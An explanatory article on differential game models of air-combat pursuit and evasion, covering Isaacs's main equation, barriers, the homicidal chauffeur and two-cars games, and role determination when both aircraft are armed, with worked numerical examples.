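# Differential game models of pursuit and evasion in air combat, and their limits for autonomous maneuver decisions

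## What does it mean to treat an air engagement as a game?

A differential game is a mathematical model of a conflict that unfolds continuously in time. Two or more players control a shared system, and differential equations describe how that system moves. Each player has their own goal and must account for what the others will do. The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory in the early 1950s, largely to study pursuit, and engineers have since used it to model fights between two aircraft. In the standard version, a pursuer tries to capture an evader, and the evader tries to avoid capture. In air combat, capture usually means that the evader has come within reach of the pursuer's weapon. Some researchers model the same fights with influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, uncertain quantities and utilities that can represent a pilot's beliefs and preferences.

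### Why neither path can be worked out alone

Mathematicians studied pursuit long before anyone thought of it as a game. In 1732 Pierre Bouguer worked out the curve a vessel follows when it chases another fleeing in a straight line, and several authors in the early twentieth century tried the harder case of a quarry running round a circle. Ciletti and Starr (1970) point out in *Differential Games*, a critical review for the US Air Force, that only the pursuer has any choice in these problems, because the evader follows a path fixed in advance.

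Isaacs ran into the limits of that approach at the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that worked largely on military problems for the Air Force. He joined its mathematics department in 1948. In a recollection reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he describes colleagues proposing one steering rule after another for a missile chasing an aircraft, and discarding each when someone thought of a way for the aircraft to defeat it. He concluded that nobody could determine the best pursuit without considering the best evasion at the same time.

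Suppose two aircraft are 5 km apart on a flat plane and can change direction instantly. The pursuer flies at 300 m/s, the evader at 250 m/s, and a gap of 1 km counts as capture. If an analyst assumes that the evader will hold a course at right angles to the initial line between them, the quickest interception is a straight run toward a point ahead of the evader, which takes about 21 seconds. But if the evader instead turns and flees directly away while the pursuer flies the planned path, the gap after 21 seconds is about 7.3 km, wider than at the start.

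Treating the engagement as a game means choosing both paths together. A pursuer who always steers straight at the evader closes the gap at 50 m/s or more, whatever the evader does. The evader can hold the closing speed to at most 50 m/s by always flying directly away, whatever the pursuer does. From 4 km apart, capture takes 80 seconds when both play this way, and neither can do better by changing course alone. This pair of strategies is a saddle point, and 80 seconds is the value of the game from that start, meaning the payoff when both play optimally.

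In *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) present this guarantee as the main attraction of the theory because it holds however the opponent behaves. They add that once the opponent's steering rule is known, the game reduces to an ordinary optimal control problem with one decision-maker. The strategy that secures the guarantee can be slower than necessary against a weak opponent. If the evader in the example stays on the crossing course, a pursuer who steers straight at it captures it in about 35 seconds, well within the guaranteed 80 but about 14 seconds slower than a pursuer who had guessed the course correctly.

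### The parts of the model

Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, sets out the ingredients that nearly every such model shares. The state s is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. The controls are what the players can choose at that instant: u for the pursuer, w for the evader. The equations of motion turn state and controls into a rate of change:

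ds/dt = f(s, u, w)

The target set is the collection of states that ends the game, for example every state in which the evader is inside the pursuer's firing range. The payoff J is a single number that scores the whole encounter:

J = K(final state) + ∫ c(s, u, w) dt

K is the payoff for how the game ends, and c is the rate at which payoff accumulates during play. With K = 0 and c = 1, J is the time to capture, which the pursuer tries to minimize and the evader to maximize. If the state never reaches the target set, Bernhard makes the payoff infinite, so the pursuer prefers any capture, however late, to none.

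The last part of the game is what each player knows. Most of the theory assumes that both players know the state exactly and immediately, though usually not the control that the other is applying at that moment. *Application of Game Theory to Tactical Development in Simulation Studies* (Hanlon, 1998), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, uses a slightly more realistic assumption for a fighter attacking a slower surveillance aircraft. Each aircraft has a circle of visual range, and its crew knows everything about the other aircraft when that aircraft is inside the circle and nothing otherwise. The surveillance aircraft has the larger circle because it has more people looking out.

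### The aircraft as a point mass

Analysts who want equations of motion that resemble a real aircraft's usually use the point-mass model. It treats the aircraft as a single point with a position, a speed and a direction of flight, and leaves out rotation about the aircraft's own axes. Six states describe each aircraft: the horizontal coordinates x and y, the altitude h, the flight-path angle γ (how steeply it climbs or dives), the heading χ and the speed v. The pilot controls the angle of attack α (between the wing and the oncoming air), the throttle η (from 0 to 1) and the bank angle μ.

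| Equation | In words |
|---|---|
| dx/dt = v cos γ cos χ | Motion along one horizontal axis |
| dy/dt = v cos γ sin χ | Motion along the other horizontal axis |
| dh/dt = v sin γ | Rate of climb |
| dγ/dt = ((L + ηT sin α) cos μ − mg cos γ) / (mv) | The upward part of lift and thrust bends the path up; weight bends it down |
| dχ/dt = (L + ηT sin α) sin μ / (mv cos γ) | The sideways part, which exists only when the aircraft banks, turns it |
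| dv/dt = (ηT cos α − D) / m − g sin γ | Thrust adds speed; drag and climbing take it away |

T is the greatest thrust available at the current height and speed, m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration, and L and D are lift and drag. Lift and drag grow with air density and the square of the speed, and also depend on the angle of attack. The heading equation is undefined in vertical flight, where cos γ is zero and heading has no meaning.

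Limits on the controls and states largely determine how an aircraft in the model can maneuver. The load factor, lift divided by weight, must stay below what the airframe and the pilot can withstand, the angle of attack below the value at which the wing stalls, and the altitude above a safe floor. Models often cap the pressure of the airflow as well. In a level turn at load factor n the turn rate is g√(n² − 1)/v, so an aircraft at 250 m/s and n = 5 turns about 11 degrees per second on a circle of roughly 1.3 km radius. At high speed the load limit caps the turn rate, and flying faster lowers it. At low speed the wing stalls before it can produce enough lift to reach the permitted load, so flying faster raises the turn rate. A model that holds speed constant therefore leaves out the pilot's decisions about when to gain speed and when to give it up.

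The point-mass model leaves out the time an aircraft needs to roll and pitch. Unless the analyst limits how fast the controls can change, the simulated aircraft can go from a left bank to a right bank instantly.

Two aircraft together have twelve state variables. Only their relative horizontal position matters, and rotating both about the same vertical axis changes nothing, so nine remain. Bernhard puts the practical limit for solving such games in full at three or four state dimensions, apart from special cases. This is why much cruder models are popular. In Isaacs's "game of two cars", which Hanlon uses, both aircraft fly in one plane at constant speeds with limited turn rates, so three variables are enough, two for relative position and one for relative heading.

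### Distance, bearing and angle-off

Most target sets for air combat can be defined with only three quantities, all based on the line from aircraft A to aircraft B. The distance is the line's length, the bearing is the angle between the line and A's velocity, and the angle-off is the angle between the line and B's velocity.

If both angles are zero, A is directly behind B and flying toward it. If the bearing is zero and the angle-off is 180 degrees, the two are meeting head-on. If both angles are 180 degrees, B is behind A, and if the bearing is 180 degrees and the angle-off is zero, they are flying directly away from each other. Seen from B, the bearing is 180 degrees minus A's angle-off, and the angle-off is 180 degrees minus A's bearing, so one set of measurements describes the geometry for both players.

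A simple target set for A would be every state in which the distance is below some limit and the bearing below another. A limit on angle-off makes sense when the weapon works only from behind. Hanlon drops the angles and uses a circle, which represents a weapon that works from every direction. *A Medium-Range Air Combat Game Solution by a Pilot Advisory System* (Shinar, Siegel and Gold, 1989) takes the target set to be the zone from which a missile is certain to hit. That zone is the solution of another pursuit-evasion game, between the missile and the aircraft it chases.

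### Payoffs, and what counts as a solution

A game is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses. A missile chasing an unarmed aircraft fits well, with time to capture or miss distance as the payoff. If u\* and w\* are the saddle-point strategies and the pursuer minimizes J, then for every other u and w:

J(u\*, w) ≤ J(u\*, w\*) ≤ J(u, w\*)

The left-hand inequality is the pursuer's guarantee and the right-hand one is the evader's. A saddle point can exist only if, at every instant, it makes no difference which player commits first. Bernhard notes that pursuit games meet this requirement when each player's controls enter only that player's own equations of motion, as they do for two separate aircraft.

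Once both pilots can shoot, their interests may partly coincide. In the NASA paper *A Formulation and Analysis of Combat Games* (1985), Heymann, Ardema and Rajan assume that each pilot prefers winning to a draw, a draw to mutual destruction, and mutual destruction to losing. Because both prefer a draw to dying together, the game is nonzero-sum, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. If two fighters are far enough apart that each can guarantee its own survival, and both do so, the result is a draw that neither can turn into a win by changing strategy alone. But Shinar and colleagues point out that a pilot may prefer mutual destruction to a draw, and that the opponent cannot know which kind of pilot he is facing. A Nash equilibrium is also weaker than a saddle point. Ciletti and Starr observe that both players could nearly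 always do better than the Nash equilibrium by coordinating, whereas coordination cannot benefit both players in a zero-sum game.

Isaacs also separated games of kind, which are about whether something happens, from games of degree, which are about how much or how soon. Hanlon, citing earlier work, notes that a pursuer with greater speed and greater sideways acceleration can always force capture eventually, even if capture requires contact. His fighter therefore wins the game of kind against the surveillance aircraft. But a fighter burns fuel quickly at low altitude, and the surveillance aircraft may need to avoid capture only for a short while, so the practical question is how soon capture happens, which is a game of degree. In games where the outcome of kind depends on the starting position, a surface called the barrier separates starting positions where the pursuer can force capture from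 those where the evader can prevent it.

### Schedules and rules

An open-loop strategy is a schedule of controls that the player fixes at the start, such as "bank left for ten seconds, then level out". A feedback strategy is a rule that gives a control for every possible state, such as "steer toward wherever the evader is now". In the example with the 5 km gap, the planned interception was open-loop and failed as soon as the evader turned. A pursuer steering by feedback would have cut the gap to about 4 km in the same 21 seconds.

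Pursuit games need feedback strategies, but the best feedback rule is often discontinuous. When the evader is directly behind the pursuer, for example, turning left and turning right are equally good for the pursuer, and the smallest displacement to either side makes one better. With a discontinuous rule, the equations of motion may have no solution, or several, and Bernhard describes the decades of work that went into defining "strategy" so that the game has a value. To find the worst outcome for a given feedback rule, however, it is enough to test it against every open-loop schedule the opponent could follow.

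### The duel as a building block, and the doubts of 1970

Isaacs's first paper on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951. In one of its games, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. A mathematical journal rejected the work, colleagues told him it was too hard or not rigorous, and RAND declined to fund the long project he wanted. He left RAND in 1954. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory appeared only in RAND's internal papers and memoranda until 1965. Isaacs published his book, *Differential Games*, that year, and interest spread quickly afterward. Its preface, excerpted in the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, names combat as the original motive.

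Lynch (1973) writes in *Differential Game Barriers and Their Application in Air-to-Air Combat*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, that limited wars fought with conventional air power also drew researchers to the subject. The simulations they already had assumed the tactics of at least one side, so anyone could object that a better reply existed, whereas a game derives the tactics of both. Nearly all of this work concerned one aircraft against one other, partly because such games are easier to solve. Shinar and colleagues also argue that when many aircraft meet, most losses come from brief duels between two of them, so the duel is a building block of the larger fight. Ciletti and Starr, however, thought that military use would eventually require a theory of teams.

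Their 1970 review held that nobody had yet shown the theory to apply to a realistic conflict, and used the one-on-one air fight to explain why. The equations of flight are highly nonlinear, so no formula solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, the partial differential equation that the value satisfies. Without the value, there is no feedback rule to give a pilot or autopilot.

Ciletti and Starr worried more about whether the game represented air combat correctly. A pilot may not know how the opposing aircraft performs, let alone its exact state. Researchers had some results for noisy or delayed measurements, but only for linear systems with quadratic payoffs, and hardly any for an opponent whose aircraft is unknown. When the players have different information, each must also estimate what the other knows, what the other believes about his opponent's knowledge, and so on without end. The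 economist John Harsanyi had solved this problem for static games by assuming that all players start from the same probabilities, but Ciletti and Starr doubted that enemies would do so.

They called their other objection "role ambiguity". The theory fixes in advance who pursues and who evades, but in a real fight the roles may switch, and both pilots may be attacking at the outset. Because the model doesn't represent the evader's weapon, a pursuer who follows the computed strategy could fly straight through the evader's field of fire on the way to a perfect firing position. They still saw one modest use for fixed-role games, mapping the regions of the state space where a given player has to be the pursuer and seeing how those regions change with the aircraft and its weapons.

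Three years later Lynch still found the theory "little used today as a practical analysis tool", and blamed researchers for doing almost nothing to show where it could be applied. He attempted to show an application by ranking fighter aircraft by their barriers, and the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory used the method when it evaluated proposals for a new lightweight fighter.

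## How does Isaacs's method decide whether the pursuer can catch the evader?

Isaacs's method calculates a game's barrier and value together, which is why Lynch could rank fighters by their barriers. The calculation runs backward in time. It starts from the states in which capture happens, finds the states that lead to them when both players play their best, and works outward from there. If the paths traced this way reach every state, the pursuer can always force capture. If they stop at a closed surface, the barrier, an evader who starts outside it can escape.

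### An equation for the value

Isaacs began by observing that optimal play stays optimal from every later state. Suppose a chase has a value of 80 seconds at the start, and both players play optimally for 30 seconds. The value must then be 50 seconds. If either player had a better continuation from this point, he could have planned on it from the beginning, and the starting value would not have been 80 seconds. Isaacs called this the tenet of transition. Bernhard equates it with the principle of optimality of Richard Bellman, who also worked at RAND.

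The equation comes from applying the tenet to a very short time Δt. Write V(s) for the value from state s. During the step the payoff grows by c Δt, the state moves by f Δt, and the rest of the game is worth V at the new state:

V(s) = min over u, max over w of [ c(s, u, w) Δt + V(s + f(s, u, w) Δt) ]

For a short step, V at the new state is close to V(s) + ∇V · f Δt. Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of rates at which V changes with each state variable, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Subtracting V(s) from both sides and dividing by Δt leaves

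min over u, max over w of [ c(s, u, w) + ∇V(s) · f(s, u, w) ] = 0

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which Isaacs called the main equation. On the target set, V equals the final payoff K. When the payoff is the time to capture, c is 1 and K is 0, so V must fall by one second per second while both sides play optimally.

The equation lists the pursuer's choice before the evader's, and in some games that order matters. Imagine a gap that widens at the rate (u − w)², where each player picks a number between −1 and 1. A pursuer who commits first does best with 0, the evader answers with 1 or −1, and the gap widens at rate 1. If the evader commits first, the pursuer copies the choice and the gap stays the same. Such a game has no single value until someone specifies who reacts to whom. The Isaacs condition rules this out by requiring, for every state s and every vector p that might turn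 out to be the gradient, that

min over u, max over w of [ c + p · f ] = max over w, min over u of [ c + p · f ]

Two separate aircraft satisfy Isaacs's minimax condition when time is the payoff, because the bracketed expression in his main equation then splits into one part that contains only u and another that contains only w. Each player can therefore optimize his own part independently.

A smooth function V that satisfies the main equation and has the right values on the target set is the value of the game. If the pursuer always applies the minimizing u, the bracket is zero or negative whatever the evader does. V then falls at least as fast as the payoff accumulates, so the total payoff can't exceed the starting value of V. Similarly, the evader can guarantee a payoff of at least that value by always applying the maximizing control. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuit-Evasion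 Between a Velocity-Constrained Double-Integrator Pursuer and a Single-Integrator Evader*, observe that checking a candidate solution is much easier than solving the equation, so many researchers guess a solution from geometry and then verify it.

### A chase with instant turns

Take a pursuer at 300 m/s and an evader at 240 m/s, 3,000 m apart, with a capture radius of 300 m. If both can change direction instantly, the obvious guess is that the evader flies directly away and the pursuer flies straight at it. The gap then closes at 60 m/s, which suggests

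V = (distance − capture radius) / (speed difference) = (3,000 − 300) / 60 = 45 seconds

The guess for V depends only on the distance and rises by 1/60 of a second for each extra meter, so ∇V · f is 1/60 times the rate at which the distance changes. The pursuer can reduce the distance by at most 300 m/s and the evader can increase it by at most 240 m/s, so the best play on both sides gives (240 − 300)/60 = −1. Adding c = 1 gives zero, so the guess satisfies the equation. V is also zero at 300 m. The pursuer covers 13.5 km in the 45 seconds and the evader 10.8 km.

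### Working backward from capture

In most games nobody can guess V, so Isaacs built it up from the target set, the one place where it is known from the start. The first step is to find the usable part of the target set's boundary, where the pursuer can force the state across. If n is the direction pointing straight out of the target set, the usable part consists of the boundary points where

min over u, max over w of [ n · f ] < 0

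Elsewhere on the boundary the evader can keep the state out. Along the usable part V is constant, so the gradient there must point straight out, and the main equation fixes its length. Once the gradient is known, the minimizing u\* and the maximizing w\* follow. The analyst then steps back a moment in time and updates both the state and the gradient p with

ds/dt = f(s, u\*, w\*)

dp/dt = −∂H/∂s, where H = c + p · f

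Repeating the step traces one optimal path backward from a point on the boundary, and doing this from every usable point produces a field of paths. In the chase with instant turns, every point of the capture circle is usable, and the paths are straight lines radiating outward. These lines reach every state, so the pursuer can force capture from any starting state.

The paths that begin at the edge of the usable part trace out the barrier. An evader on such a path only grazes the target set. A small mistake by the evader leads to capture soon afterward, while a small mistake by the pursuer leads to capture much later or never, so V jumps from one side of the barrier to the other and its gradient there is infinite. Dividing the main equation by the length of the gradient makes the c term vanish, which leaves a condition on the direction n perpendicular to the barrier:

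min over u, max over w of [ n · f ] = 0

Isaacs called such a surface semipermeable. At every point on it, the pursuer can keep the state from crossing to the evader's side, and the evader can keep it from crossing to the pursuer's side.

### Limiting the pursuer's turn

In Isaacs's "homicidal chauffeur" game, a driver pursues a pedestrian. The only change to the chase is that the pursuer can't turn more tightly than a circle of radius R, while the evader can still change direction instantly. For an aircraft in a level 9 g turn at 300 m/s, R is about 1,026 m.

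Put the origin at the pursuer, with the y-axis along its nose and the x-axis to its right. The state is then just the evader's position (x, y), and it changes according to

dx/dt = −(v_P/R) u y + v_E sin ψ

dy/dt = (v_P/R) u x − v_P + v_E cos ψ

Here v_P and v_E are the pursuer's and evader's speeds, u runs from −1 for the hardest left turn to 1 for the hardest right turn, and ψ is the evader's heading measured clockwise from the pursuer's. The evader controls ψ directly, so it is not a state variable.

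The pursuer can now use only a small part of the capture circle. Turning swings the evader around the pursuer without changing the distance between them, so at a point φ degrees off the pursuer's nose, the evader does best to fly straight outward. The distance then changes at a rate of v_E − v_P cos φ, and it shrinks only where cos φ exceeds the speed ratio q = v_E/v_P. With q = 0.8, the usable part is the arc within about 37 degrees of the nose on either side.

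Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, a Stanford report for the US Air Force, works out the paths that lead back from this arc. According to the main equation, the pursuer should turn as hard as it can one way or the other, except in special places, and the evader should fly at right angles to the contours of equal capture time. Over the ground the evader's path is then a straight line. So if the pursuer turns right through an angle a (in radians) and catches the evader φ off its nose, the chase must have started with the evader at

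x = R(1 − cos a) + (l − qRa) sin(φ + a)

y = R sin a + (l − qRa) cos(φ + a)

where l is the capture radius. The terms with l alone place the evader on the capture circle at the end, and those with qRa take it back along its straight run.

The right-hand branch of the barrier is the path with φ = arccos q, at the edge of the usable part, and the left-hand branch is its mirror image. Whether the pursuer can catch the evader from everywhere depends on whether the two branches meet in front of it. As a grows, x on the right-hand branch first shrinks and then grows again. The rate of change of x with a is

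R sin a − qR sin(φ + a) + (l − qRa) cos(φ + a)

At φ + a = 90 degrees the last term vanishes and sin a equals cos φ, which is q, so the first two terms cancel. The branch is therefore closest to the centerline when a = arcsin q, and there

x = l − R [ √(1 − q²) + q arcsin q − 1 ]

If this is positive, the branches never touch. Capture from every starting position therefore requires

l/R > √(1 − q²) + q arcsin q − 1

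Merz obtains the same condition by finding when the two branches just touch. The condition applies when (l/R)² + q² is below 1, because otherwise no path can graze the edge of the usable part.

For q = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.342, and with R at 1,026 m the capture radius must exceed about 351 m. The capture radius in the example is 300 m, so the barrier closes. Its branches meet about 509 m in front of the pursuer and enclose a small curved triangle between that point and the capture circle. The pursuer can catch an evader that starts inside the triangle, but one that starts 3,000 m away can escape forever. The value of the game rises from 45 seconds to infinity, although neither speed has changed.

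### Why a faster pursuer can miss

The evader escapes by stepping aside at the last moment, which Merz compares to a bullfighter's tactic. Suppose the evader flees straight ahead until the pursuer is about 821 m behind, then breaks off at a right angle, and the pursuer turns after it as hard as it can. After 3.2 seconds the pursuer has turned through 53 degrees and drawn level with the evader. It has moved 410 m to the side and the evader has moved 761 m, which leaves a gap of 351 m. At that moment the two are moving sideways at the same speed, so the pursuer gets no closer. It flies past and has to come around again, and the evader repeats the maneuver.

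Flying faster barely helps the pursuer. At a fixed load factor, turn radius grows with the square of speed, so the wider turn offsets nearly all of the advantage of the extra speed. The following results are for an evader at 240 m/s and a pursuer at 9 g.

| Pursuer's speed | Turn radius | Speed ratio q | Capture radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 712 m | 0.96 | 367 m |
| 300 m/s | 1,026 m | 0.80 | 351 m |
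| 400 m/s | 1,823 m | 0.60 | 339 m |
| 600 m/s | 4,103 m | 0.40 | 333 m |

As the pursuer's speed increases without limit, the capture radius it needs approaches about 328 m, which is the square of the evader's speed divided by twice the pursuer's sideways acceleration. A pursuer flying at 300 m/s with a weapon range of 300 m would have to turn at about 10.5 g to catch the evader.

### When the barrier stays open

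With a capture radius of 400 m instead of 300 m, the branches do not meet, leaving a passage about 100 m wide roughly 821 m ahead of the pursuer. The pursuer can now catch the evader from any starting position, but it may need to take a detour. If the evader is 3,000 m straight ahead, the pursuer flies directly after it and catches it in 43 seconds, the same time it would need if it could turn instantly.

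If the evader is off to one side, the pursuer may need to turn first. When a direct turn works, Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* that, on the optimal paths, the pursuer turns until its nose points at the evader's starting position, then flies straight through it, while the evader flees along that same line from the start.

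If the evader is too close to the pursuer's side, the direct turn fails. The open barrier and another line that continues it enclose a region on each side of the pursuer. When the evader is in one of these regions, the pursuer's best play is usually to turn away first, to gain enough room to come back with the evader in front of it. With a 400 m capture radius, the barrier extends about 4.5 km to the side, so an evader 3 km off the pursuer's wing is well inside the region on that side. Such an evader often does best to follow the pursuer for a while, because staying close behind delays when the pursuer can turn back on it.

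So even this simple game needs several families of paths, and they meet along lines where the value has a kink or a jump or where the players change what they do. Isaacs called them singular surfaces, which are curves when the state has only two variables. The barrier is one. Merz lists several others in the chauffeur game:

| Surface | Where it occurs | What happens on it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal line | Straight ahead of the pursuer | Paths from both sides merge, and the pursuer stops turning and chases in a straight line |
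| Dispersal line | Behind the pursuer | Left and right turns are equally good, and the pursuer picks one |
| Equivocal line | From the end of an open barrier to the centerline or the capture circle | The evader has two equally good courses, and the pursuer's turn rate depends on which one it takes |
| Switch envelope | Near the barrier, for some speeds and radii | The pursuer reverses its turn, and incoming paths touch the line at a tangent |
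| Focal line | Continues from the upper end of some switch envelopes | Paths join it from both sides, and the evader runs along it whatever the pursuer does |

The last two don't appear in Isaacs's book, and Merz believed they were new to the whole theory.

### Why nobody can say in advance where the surfaces lie

An analyst can't find singular surfaces by following a single path backward. In an optimal control problem with one decision-maker, the vector p changes continuously along an optimal path, so the analyst can follow that path without looking at its neighbors. Bernhard explains that in a game p can jump partway along a path. To find where, one has to construct the whole field of paths and see where families of them collide or leave gaps. Mathematicians have worked out conditions that must hold at a singular surface. For example, the value must agree on both sides if it has only a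 kink there. But these conditions don't determine how many surfaces a new game has or where they are. Hanlon adds that no one has so far classified the possible types systematically.

Bernhard notes that in most examples only part of the surface computed backward from the edge of the usable part is a real barrier. In the closed chauffeur game, for instance, the surface's two branches continue past the point where they meet, and the analyst has to discard everything beyond it. Where pieces of a barrier join, the analyst must also check that the corner does not "leak", meaning that neither player can steer the state through the barrier there.

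Researchers at Stanford thought for a while that little remained to learn about the chauffeur game and moved on to the harder game of two cars. Difficulties there made them doubt that they understood the simpler game, so Merz went back to it. He found more than twenty qualitatively different forms of solution, depending only on q and l/R. Isaacs had covered a rather narrow range of these two numbers. Merz believed his solution was complete but had no proof. He relied on having computed many cases and seen the pattern of paths change smoothly between them. He also warned that until paths fill the entire space, none of them strictly counts as a solution, since a better one might still turn up.

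Isaacs defended this case-by-case approach in the preface to his book, excerpted by the University of St Andrews. He thought the cases varied so much that any general theorem about existence and uniqueness would be unwieldy. Mathematicians later found a general answer to one part of the problem. A value with kinks has no gradient there, so it can't satisfy the main equation everywhere in the ordinary sense, and many wrong functions satisfy it everywhere except at their own kinks. In 1983 Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the viscosity solution, a definition that replaces the missing gradient with inequalities on smooth functions that touch the candidate from above or below. Bernhard reports that for a large class of games of finite duration, the value is the only bounded, uniformly continuous function that meets this definition. The definition identifies the right function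 but doesn't provide a formula for it, and finding the kinks still takes a separate calculation for each game.

### The game of two cars

The evader's sidestep in the chauffeur game depends on changing direction in an instant, which no aircraft can do. In the game of two cars the evader has a minimum turn radius of its own, and its heading relative to the pursuer, θ, becomes a third state variable. With the same axes as before, and with w between −1 and 1 for the evader's turn,

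dx/dt = −(v_P/R_P) u y + v_E sin θ

dy/dt = (v_P/R_P) u x − v_P + v_E cos θ

dθ/dt = (v_E/R_E) w − (v_P/R_P) u

In the simplest case, both aircraft have the same speed and turn radius. Merz's *The Game of Two Identical Cars* shows that the barrier is then always closed. If the aircraft start on parallel headings, the evader can keep the distance constant forever by copying every turn the pursuer makes. The pursuer can force capture only if the evader starts within a limited region around it, and the shape of that region depends on the relative heading.

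Two identical fighters meeting head-on illustrate the method. Each flies at 300 m/s and can turn at 9 g, and the pursuer has the 300 m capture radius. If they are on a collision course, the evader has to break left or right, and either is equally good. The pursuer turns toward the same side until its nose is tangent to the evader's turning circle, then flies straight. By calculation from Merz's description of these paths, the pursuer forces capture if the two begin less than about 2,700 m apart. If their courses are offset sideways by 300 m, the limit falls to two turn radii, or 2,052 m. From exactly that position, both aircraft turn through a quarter circle in 5.4 seconds and finish on the same heading with the evader 300 m ahead, and the pursuer never gets closer. *HJ-Gauss*, a 2026 paper on numerical solution, recomputes this barrier and matches the standard results.

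Hanlon cites a 1967 result by E. Cockayne that a pursuer with more speed and more sideways acceleration can always catch the evader. Suppose the 240 m/s evader in the worked chase can pull 8 g. It turns in a smaller circle than the pursuer, 740 m against 1,026 m, and turns faster, at 18.6 degrees per second against 16.8. But it has less speed and less sideways acceleration, so it can't escape. Capture in this chase takes 45 seconds if both aircraft can turn instantly, never happens if only the pursuer's turns are limited, and is certain with these limits on both.

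For fighters flying at constant speed in two dimensions, turning more tightly or at a higher rate than the pursuer isn't enough to escape. If the pursuer is faster, the evader also needs at least as much sideways acceleration. Otherwise, the pursuer can eventually catch it even with a short-range weapon.

Even when the pursuer can catch the evader from any starting position, capture can be slow. Hanlon's fighter flies at 205 m/s and turns on an 800 m circle, while his surveillance aircraft flies at 103 m/s and turns on a 360 m circle. The fighter has almost twice the sideways acceleration, so its barrier is open and it can capture from anywhere. But with a capture radius of 100 m, it can catch the surveillance aircraft directly only from a region in front of its nose. From other positions, it may have to turn away and come back. The region is narrowest when the aircraft meet head-on, so the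 slower aircraft benefits from turning toward its attacker. Turning away matters more when the fighter can lose sight of its target during the maneuver, a case Hanlon goes on to study.

Lynch used the same ideas to ask which design change would most improve a fighter's capability. He built his models in stages, first with no turn limits, then with a turn limit on the pursuer, then with limits on both aircraft, and looked at how the barrier moved as he changed the design. More thrust relative to weight improved the fighter's capability more than tighter turns or a better weapon did. The chauffeur game can't test this result because it fixes speed and doesn't include thrust. Lynch added a model with changing speed to estimate how much the constant-speed results leave out.

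Most other studies of these games also narrow the problem. According to *Interception in differential pursuit/evasion games* (2011), they assume a linear game, fixed speed ratios, or turn radii that stay constant for periods of time. To allow more general motion, the paper drops optimal play and examines only the conditions under which the pursuer is guaranteed to intercept the evader, however long it takes.

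All of these results also assume that the pursuer is fixed in advance. Olsder and Breakwell, in *Role determination in an aerial dogfight*, kept the three state variables and the constant speeds but gave each aircraft its own lethal range, and wrote a program to divide up the possible starting positions. A NASA study, *A differential game solution to the Coplanar tail-chase aerial combat problem*, computed the roles as a function of the geometry for a slower, more maneuverable aircraft against a faster opponent.

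## What changes when both aircraft can attack?

Olsder and Breakwell gave each aircraft a weapon, but their solution still makes one aircraft the pursuer and the other the evader from each starting position. Researchers called the problem of deciding which is which "role determination". Merz studied it for NASA in 1975 in *Application of Differential Game Theory to Role-Determination in Aerial Combat*. Most researchers believed that whichever player can win should pursue and the other should evade. Heymann and colleagues argued that this is often wrong when both players are armed, because an attacker must also watch the opponent's weapon, and a losing player may do better by threatening than by running.

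In one model, two vehicles move in a plane, each with a cone-shaped weapon zone that points wherever the vehicle is heading. Vehicle A needs only a slight turn to bring B into its cone, but B is faster and turns better. If B runs, A may catch it at once. If B turns to attack, it may hit A first. B may do best by moving away from A's cone just enough to survive while it swings its own cone around. Even if B can win that way, A should still attack, because having to avoid A's cone delays B's win. Labeling either vehicle the pursuer or the evader would not help its driver.

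### Four ways a fight can end

A two-target game gives each player a target set instead of fixing one as pursuer and the other as evader. If the state enters only A's target set, A wins, and if it enters only B's, B wins. If it enters the region where the two sets overlap, both players die. If it enters neither set before a time limit, the fight is a draw. Solving the game of kind means dividing all starting states into four zones, one for each outcome.

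In a winning zone, one player can force a win whatever the other does. In the draw zone, each player can guarantee his own survival. In the mutual-destruction zone, as Shinar and colleagues describe it, both players have to keep attacking, because a player who eases off may let the state move into the opponent's winning zone. They could reach the draw zone only if both eased off at the same time.

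Heymann and colleagues built a small example, the turret game, in which all four outcomes occur. Player A turns a weapon. Player B can circle A at a fixed distance and turn its own weapon, but the faster it circles, the more slowly it can turn the weapon. Suppose A's weapon turns at up to 20 degrees per second. B can either circle or turn its weapon at up to 10 degrees per second, or do both more slowly. At the start, A's weapon has to turn 60 degrees to point at B, and B's has to turn 40 degrees to point at A.

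From this position A wins whatever B does, and B can last at most 6 seconds, by evading. Role determination would wrongly predict that B wins by attacking, because it compares two chases in which only one aircraft attacks. If A pursues, it gains 10 degrees per second and hits B after 6 seconds. If B pursues, it needs 4 seconds. But B has to stop circling to turn its weapon at full speed, and A's weapon then bears on it after 3 seconds.

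| B's top circling speed | Turn B's weapon still needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees per second | 40 degrees | A wins |
| 10 degrees per second | 30 degrees | Mutual destruction after 3 seconds |
| 10 degrees per second | 20 degrees | B wins after 2 seconds |
| 20 degrees per second | 40 degrees | Draw, because B can circle as fast as A turns |

The mutual-destruction cases lie on a line between the two winning zones. A player on that line who delays attacking is destroyed without destroying its opponent. If B can circle at 30 degrees per second, it wins even from the original position, but only if it evades first. It circles for a little over 2 seconds, until A's weapon is more than 80 degrees behind, then stops and turns its weapon for 4 seconds. If B followed the pursuit calculation and attacked immediately, it would be destroyed after 3 seconds.

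Falco and Cohen (1972) had already applied the four outcomes to aircraft in *Strategy Synthesis in Aerial Dogfight Game Models*, a report from the aircraft maker Grumman. They put two aircraft on a grid, let them move in turn, and ranked the outcomes for each player in the order win, draw, mutual destruction, loss.

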